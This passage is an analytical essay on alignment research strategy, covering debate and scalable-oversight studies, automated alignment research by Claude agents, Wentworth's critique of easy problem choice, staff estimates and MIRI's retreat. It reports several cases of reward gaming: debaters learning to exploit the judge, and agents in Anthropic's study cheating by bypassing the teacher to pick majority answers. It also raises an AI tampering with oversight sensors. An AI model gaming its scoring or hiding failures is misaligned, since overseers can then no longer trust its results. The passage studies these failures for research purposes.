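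This is encouraging because the researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a mistaken belief about the topic. But a coin toss would get 50 per cent, so 57.6 per cent is far from reliable supervision. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3 per cent. AI judges gained less consistently. Debate improved GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 79.0 per cent, although that fall could be due to chance.

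Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, asked whether debate could provide a better training signal. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, another criticised it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. In three of five combinations of models, the judge did better with a critic than with the proposer alone, mainly because it approved fewer wrong answers. The critic did not help in the other two. It helped only if it was better than the judge at spotting errors and the judge checked its objections instead of summarising them. A single critique worked about as well as a longer debate.

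Researchers have also begun to train models through debate. According to Carro and colleagues, one 2026 study provided the first evidence that this reduces reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how it is scored. In another study, debate training improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

All of this depends on models that can follow instructions and argue coherently. RLHF helped to produce such models, which gives the stepping-stone claim some support. But relying on them can also cause problems. Carro and colleagues had to require debaters to stick to an assigned line of argument, because models trained to be truthful might otherwise have agreed with each other.

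The hard goal is still far off. Elasky and colleagues used problems whose answers a computer can check, so nobody needs a debate to find the right one. They also describe a 2025 study of four oversight games. Debate did best, but every method succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) calls it premature to rank debate, recursive reward modelling and similar methods for practical use with AI agents. Bowkis and colleagues, including Irving, who is now at the UK's AI Security Institute, report minimal progress on training AI to work reliably on tasks that people are bad at judging.

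It is less clear that RLHF's success caused the delay. Ngo's account suggests that product work absorbed the people who might have gone further, but no one has published figures on how they divided their time. Christiano offers another explanation. In a reply to a critic, he says that most of the methods that followed RLHF did not work very well on GPT-3. If so, researchers who had gone straight to debate in 2018 would have been working with models too weak to argue usefully. Work on the hard goal may have had to wait for better models, which work on the demonstrable goal helped to produce.

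### Automated alignment research

In a newer, similar hedge, companies want AI agents to take over much of alignment research and have started with problems that a computer can score. Anthropic's stated reason is that safety research has to keep pace as AI begins to build itself.

In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on a stand-in for scalable oversight. A weak model teaches a stronger one, as people might one day have to teach a system more capable than themselves. The score is the share of the gap between them that the student closes:

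(student's result − teacher's result) / (student's best possible result − teacher's result)

The score is 0.75 if the teacher gets 60 per cent, the student could reach 80 per cent with perfect teaching, and the student actually reaches 75 per cent. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days. The Claude agents reached 0.97 after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. Their best method scored 0.94 on mathematics problems they had not worked on and 0.47 on programming. When Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its normal training system, it produced no significant improvement.

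The agents also tried to cheat. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct, so it bypassed the teacher and had the student choose that answer. Anthropic's researchers understood the task well enough to catch this and disqualify the entry, but they may not be able to recognise such tricks in harder research.

Anthropic says it chose the problem because, unlike most alignment problems, it has a single objective score. It adds that if the agents found much better ways for a weak teacher to train a strong student, researchers could use those methods to train AI on tasks without a clear score, such as planning a research project. Christiano made the same kind of promise for RLHF.

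*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the study of ten alignment failures mentioned earlier, moved further towards what can be measured. Chen, Wen and Kirchner say they chose faults such as deception and flattery partly because public benchmarks exist for them but not for scalable oversight. For all ten faults, the agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, found methods that improved results on a benchmark they had never seen. Their methods also beat experienced researchers' best ideas on all seven faults for which people had proposed any. The comparison favours the agents, because they could revise their methods over about 150 attempts and the people could not revise theirs. Improvements from training against only one benchmark did not carry over to others, so using several measures of the same fault gave some protection against Goodhart's law here too.

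Chen and colleagues have a good safety reason for their choice, since an agent's mistake is less likely to slip past a fallible reviewer on a task with an objective score. But they acknowledge in the full paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, that they did not test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Hubinger's main worry about future systems is roughly that kind of training.

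Ngo predicts that this work will speed up AI self-improvement much more than the work's supporters expect, because making models better at alignment research is very similar to making them better at capabilities research. Marks replies that if each generation of models will help to make the next one safe, even small improvements in their honesty and usefulness are valuable. Both can be right, and which effect matters more depends on whether the agents become useful for the hard parts of alignment as quickly as they do for improving capabilities. They may not, since capabilities research has far more scored tasks.

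Bowkis and colleagues describe a danger that is greater with automated research than it was with RLHF. A company that relies on automated research must eventually combine many results into one judgement about whether its next model is safe. Suppose three tests would each miss a dangerous model one time in ten. If their errors are independent, all three will miss it one time in a thousand. If the same AI designed them all and they share a blind spot, all three could miss it as often as one time in ten. Debate and recursive reward modelling offer no good solution to this problem, so progress on the new hedge now depends on the hard goal that the earlier one left unfinished.

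Ngo proposes that people who make complicated bets on their own impact should say publicly which beliefs the bet depends on, and admit when one of those beliefs turns out to be wrong. Anthropic could do this for automated research by naming the first unscored task it will attempt, the date by which it expects a result, and the outcome that would make it stop.

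## Which problems alignment researchers choose and who stays in the field

Anthropic chose its first project for automated researchers because the problem had a single objective score. John Wentworth, an alignment theorist, argues in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) that most people in the field choose problems in much the same way, working on what is easy to study even when it has little bearing on whether humanity survives. He compares them to the drunk in the joke who lost his keys in a park but looks for them under a streetlight because that is where the light is.

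### Alice and Bob

His main explanation is selection. In his example, two new researchers, Alice and Bob, each get funding for a few months. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows even when its answers are false. She learns why the problem is hard, correctly realises that she has no traction, and moves to technical governance. Bob works on debate and soon has some small but tangible results. He feels he is making progress, so he carries on and his funders keep paying, even though nobody can easily measure whether his work makes a disaster less likely.

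The argument can explain the state of a whole field only if visible output earns funding and status, newcomers copy the people who remain, and the easy problems are not the ones that decide the outcome.

Newcomers who copy the existing field's choice of problems can amplify the effect of unequal retention. Suppose 100 people join each year and half choose hard problems. Each year, a fifth of the people working on hard problems stay, compared with four-fifths of those working on easier ones. The field settles at about 63 people on hard problems and 250 on easier ones, so only 20 per cent work on hard problems. If later newcomers split in that same proportion, the share falls to about 6 per cent once numbers settle again. If newcomers then match the new split, the share eventually settles at less than 2 per cent.

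The histories of DARPA and RLHF make the funding premise easy to believe, but Wentworth gives no data on copying. He also assumes that the easy problems are the wrong ones, and refers readers who disagree to earlier essays. As he acknowledges, selection would fill a field with easy problems even if those were the right ones to work on. The story of Alice and Bob therefore can't show by itself that anything has gone wrong.

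Selection can also act on ideas. In an essay, Wentworth imagines the head of an AI company who consults two safety thinkers. One believes that alignment is very hard and incompatible with racing to build advanced AI, while the other's views leave some room for racing. The company adopts a version of the second thinker's views that is even friendlier to racing. A later reviewer disliked most of the essay but agreed that AI companies have incentives to think alignment is easy.

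### Flinching from a hard problem

Wentworth thinks selection is only part of the explanation, because newcomers often drift towards easy problems before anyone has judged their work. His example is Carol, who is also studying latent knowledge. She notices that an AI might tamper with the sensors people use to check on it, which could make failures undetectable and remove the feedback researchers normally rely on. She briefly wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without trusting the sensors, but she sees no way to begin and turns back to something easier within seconds.

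After choosing what to work on, Carol may justify it by adding an assumption that simplifies the problem, or by saying that her work will help with near-term systems, which will then solve the harder problems. Wentworth thinks that most often she doesn't ask whether the work helps, because her friends treat it as useful. *Focus on the Hardest Part First* adds that retreating to an easier problem is especially worrying when that problem gives quick feedback, because the researcher then constantly feels that they are making progress. Quick feedback is also one of the main benefits that defenders claim for a demonstrable goal.

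A reason for choosing a research problem can be both convenient and sound. Leike's plan also relies on near-term systems to help align later ones, and its success depends on whether they can. Wentworth's evidence for flinching is mostly his own observation of researchers, along with a colleague's workshop where people tried to solve puzzle game levels on the first attempt. Participants apparently kept adding assumptions and insisting that the puzzle was impossible without them.

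Selection and flinching could leave the field looking the same, but researchers could tell them apart using training programme records that show which problem each person planned to study, when they switched to another, and whether any results or funding decisions had come in by then. If selection is the main cause, people should stay with hard problems until they learn they are not making progress or run out of money, and then many should leave the field. If flinching is the main cause, they should switch problems within weeks and stay in the field. A funder could also guarantee several years of salary to a random group of applicants. This should keep people who would have left for lack of money, but it would have little effect on someone like Carol.

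Wentworth's remedy is to recruit people with roughly the technical skill of a physicist a few years past a doctorate, who he thinks often see how to approach the hard problems. He blames the field's reliance on student clubs in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good by comparing the effects of different actions. He thinks the typical science undergraduates who join these clubs lack the technical background. The reviewer replied that Wentworth was wrong about several checkable facts, including the background of researchers at MATS, an alignment training programme.

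If Wentworth is right about skill, though, Bob's choice did very little harm to work on the hard goal, because Bob would probably have made no headway on it. The important losses would be capable people who never enter the field or who leave too soon. A physics doctoral student commented on the essay that they wanted to help but knew of no way in except MATS, which sounded likely to lead to streetlight research. This is only one anonymous comment, but it describes that kind of loss.

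### Replies from other researchers

One participant replied that alignment researchers can defend their choices in detail. Nearly all the alignment researchers this participant knew claimed to be working on the main problem, and about 90 per cent were doing work that looked useful for it. To this participant, Wentworth's view seemed to imply that he could convince these researchers their agendas were doomed, and they were fairly sure he couldn't. Another participant, who had met between 100 and 200 people in AI safety over two years, thought the vast majority were doing comfortable, tractable work. Both were describing people they happened to know, and the first acknowledged that things might be very different in universities and training programmes.

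Wentworth answered that researchers seldom claim their work will solve alignment. When he explains why an approach falls short, they usually say that it could still be part of a larger solution or a step towards something better. He objects that making a useful part of a solution nobody has yet designed is itself hard, and that they have not done the work it requires. The objection applies to any hedged agenda that presents its demonstrable goal as a step towards its hard one. It is a reason to ask for a specific argument that the first goal will help with the second, but it can't show that no such argument exists.

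The reviewer who criticised Wentworth's facts argues that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is "actually correct prioritization by tractability". Suppose a man's lost keys have a 10 per cent chance of being under the streetlight, where he would certainly find them, and a 90 per cent chance of being in the dark park, where he would find them only one time in twenty. Searching under the light succeeds 10 per cent of the time and searching the park 4.5 per cent, so he should begin under the light. In the joke, he knows the keys are in the park, just as Wentworth assumes that the easy problems are not the bottleneck.

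This defence is weaker for a whole field than for one person. Once enough people are working on the problems that are easier to study, another researcher there adds little. A theorist in the discussion agreed that work on current models is valuable but argued that an additional researcher would now do more good working on foundations.

Leo Gao, whose defence of full interpretability appears earlier, compared Wentworth's complaint to an old dispute about AI. Some language and vision researchers insisted that neural networks only imitated the surface of intelligence, so making them larger was no progress on the real problem, but this view became steadily harder to maintain. Gao argued that partial measures can likewise turn out to be early steps towards a general solution, even if people with a theory of the hard part can't see how. He also pointed out that most work in many fields is bad,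 partly because of poor incentives, while a few people still do good work.

Wentworth accepted this but said that in alignment the bad work was also the most popular. Gao replied that popularity had been a poor guide in AI too, since many academics disliked GPT-2 and an important paper on how performance improves with scale went almost unnoticed at first. Wentworth conceded that with about ten times as much time as he expected to have, interpretability would plausibly be on track to handle the core problems. Another critic of the field thought that collective work on whatever is easiest to study would eventually solve alignment, but far too late. Part of the dispute is therefore about how much time is available, as in the earlier illustration of grant renewals.

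Other critics found the blanket dismissal unfair. An organiser of ILIAD, a theory conference that Wentworth had praised, defended sparse autoencoders, debate and alarming demonstrations, which probably influence policy more than a long conceptual essay. The organiser also wanted more theoretical research and worried that antagonising everyone else would make that research harder to argue for. A colleague added that theorists who disagree with the mainstream should turn their ideas into an experiment or a working model, because it is easy to fool oneself with beautiful philosophy.

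### Estimated staff by agenda

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) has the best available estimates of the number of people working on many research agendas. It counts them in full-time equivalents, so two half-time researchers count as one.

| Agenda | Estimated full-time equivalents |
|---|---|
| Improving models' behaviour through further training | over 500 |
| Reverse-engineering networks | 100–200 |
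| Sparse autoencoders and similar methods | 50–100 |
| Pragmatic interpretability | 30–60 |
| Proofs that a safety method would work given enough resources | 5–10 |
| Formal explanations that predict extreme behaviour in networks | 1–10 |
| Natural abstractions, a theory of how different systems come to share concepts | 1–10 |
| The learning-theoretic agenda, a mathematical theory of people and AIs as agents | 3 |

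The last four agendas are theoretical. Arb Research estimates 1–10 people for each of four other theoretical agendas, which brings the total to between 14 and 73. This total leaves out agent foundations, which develops mathematical and philosophical accounts of what an agent is and what aligning one would mean. It also counts some people twice, such as Wentworth, who is listed under two agendas. Pragmatic interpretability alone might have as many people as all eight theoretical agendas.

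Researchers can work on the hard goal without doing theory, however, and Wentworth himself says that people outside theory also make headway. Reverse-engineering is also a hard goal, and roughly three times as many people work on it as on pragmatic interpretability. So the demonstrable goal had not displaced the hard one within interpretability by 2025. The figures fit Google DeepMind's belief that most researchers in this area still preferred curiosity-driven science to proxy tasks.

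These estimates are rough. Arb Research spent only about two hours on each entry. The entry for pragmatic interpretability lists ten people, including the philosopher David Chalmers and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who are unlikely to spend much time on proxy tasks. The same ten names and the same estimate of 30–60 appear under "other interpretability", so the number may describe a broader group. Arb Research also says it mostly captures work that researchers can already write up as a paper, so the count could easily miss somebody who has spent three years on a hard problem without publishing.

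Counting agendas by the problems they aim at doesn't help much in showing which problems researchers work on. *Orthodox Problems* (2025), on the website of Arb Research's Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, lists 24 agendas that address the difficulty of specifying human values and six that address why a capable system might resist correction. But one of the 24 involves adjusting a model's internal activity to "slightly encourage the model to be nice". That may be a useful safeguard, but few people would call it an attempt to solve the problem of specifying human values.

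Changes over time are also hard to follow because the categories themselves have changed. The top-level categories were "control" and "understanding" in 2024, but according to Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety (2025), the main division is now between methods that look inside a model and methods that don't.

### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's retreat

Few people work on theory, partly because its best-known institution, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave up on it. MIRI pioneered agent foundations, and *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) lists it in that category with ten staff and a closure date of 2024. The date can only refer to its research programme, since MIRI was still raising money in *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025). Ten people are a large loss to a field in which several agendas have fewer.

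A theorist whom MIRI once paid argues that the retreat also discouraged possible successors. When MIRI essentially declared defeat, many people concluded that any similar approach was doomed. Its extreme pessimism also encouraged people to reason that if MIRI was right there was no hope anyway, so they might as well assume it was wrong and work on something else. The theorist thinks neither conclusion follows. MIRI made real progress even though it gave too little attention to earlier research and was poorly organised, so another group might do better.

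At least some people did draw the first conclusion. In a separate discussion, one commenter argued that MIRI still had money for technical research but had chosen not to spend it that way, and that an organisation with its experience deserved to be taken seriously. Someone replied that MIRI could be right about its own programme and still be wrong about some other theoretical approaches. Wu's model of problems of unknown difficulty includes the same uncertainty.

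Some people who like the programme still have doubts about it. In the discussion of *What just happened?*, an early contributor to agent foundations, who is credited with the main result of one of its papers, called it "an extremely fun field of math/philosophy" but saw little connection to the AI systems that companies are now building. Ngo is more hopeful. He argues that theories as simple as Newton's usually seem impossible until someone finds them, though he accepts that some subjects have never produced one. He also wants to use a theory of agents to align neural networks that companies would build anyway, whereas he thinks MIRI wanted one mainly to build a safe system from scratch. If he is right, MIRI's failure is weaker evidence against his version.

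If the theorist's account is right, MIRI's retreat reduced work on the hard goal, and rewards for demonstrations played no part. The institute left because it judged its own work hopeless, and others followed its judgement. A funder who wanted to reverse this would need to give people reasons to think another attempt could succeed, which cutting grants for interpretability would not do.

### What a small share can show

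A small share of researchers on the hard goal is not enough to establish crowding out. The field as a whole has grown quickly. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* puts technical staff at about 300 in 2022 and 620 in 2025, well above the 484 that its earlier model had predicted. Suppose, purely for illustration, that theory had 10 per cent of the technical staff in 2022 and 6 per cent in 2025. Its share would have fallen by two-fifths, but the number of theorists would have risen from 30 to 37. (The real share is hard to calculate, because Arb Research counts more than 500 people in post-training work alone and so must define the field more broadly.)

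Many of the new people might never have worked on theory. Safety teams make up less than 5 per cent of staff at each of the five large AI companies that Arb Research compares, so far more engineers work on capabilities than on safety. An engineer who moves from capabilities work to monitoring models adds to alignment research without taking researchers away from the hard goal. The same could be true of an undergraduate who would otherwise have joined a software company.

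Even Alice's departure is a doubtful case of crowding out. She left because she had no traction, and she went into governance, not to Bob's project. She might have done the same if nobody had funded work on debate. Bob's success harmed the hard goal only if his grant used money that would have kept Alice, or someone better placed, working on it, or if his success persuaded later newcomers not to try.

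Funding sources affect which problems researchers choose. According to Arb Research, AI companies pay for most post-training work, and Google DeepMind and Anthropic are among the funders of pragmatic interpretability. Most of that money would probably not have gone to outside theorists. The learning-theoretic agenda gets support from ARIA, the UK's AI Security Institute, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. The AI Security Institute also funds and employs people to work on proofs about safety methods. Arb Research gives no amounts for either agenda. ARIA also reserved money for the 22 theory projects in Safeguarded AI, but those grants supported only one approach.

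Crowding out is more plausible within a philanthropic budget. Coefficient Giving supports the learning-theoretic agenda, which has three people, and has also put more than $1 million into research on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave much more widely. An estimated 10 to 50 people work on emergent misalignment, and the research quickly produced many results. The money spent on it could have gone to theory, but whether it would have depends on how many credible theorists applied and were turned down, and on whether the funder could recognise them.

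Coefficient Giving could use its own records to check whether funding demonstrable work crowds out theory. It could compare the theory proposals it rejected in years when it spent heavily on demonstrable work with those it rejected in other years, and track what the applicants did next. If good theorists moved to easier topics after a rejection, that would be evidence of crowding out. If hardly anyone had applied, the shortage would come from recruitment or the problems themselves, and moving money away from demonstrable work would achieve little until more people were ready to use it.
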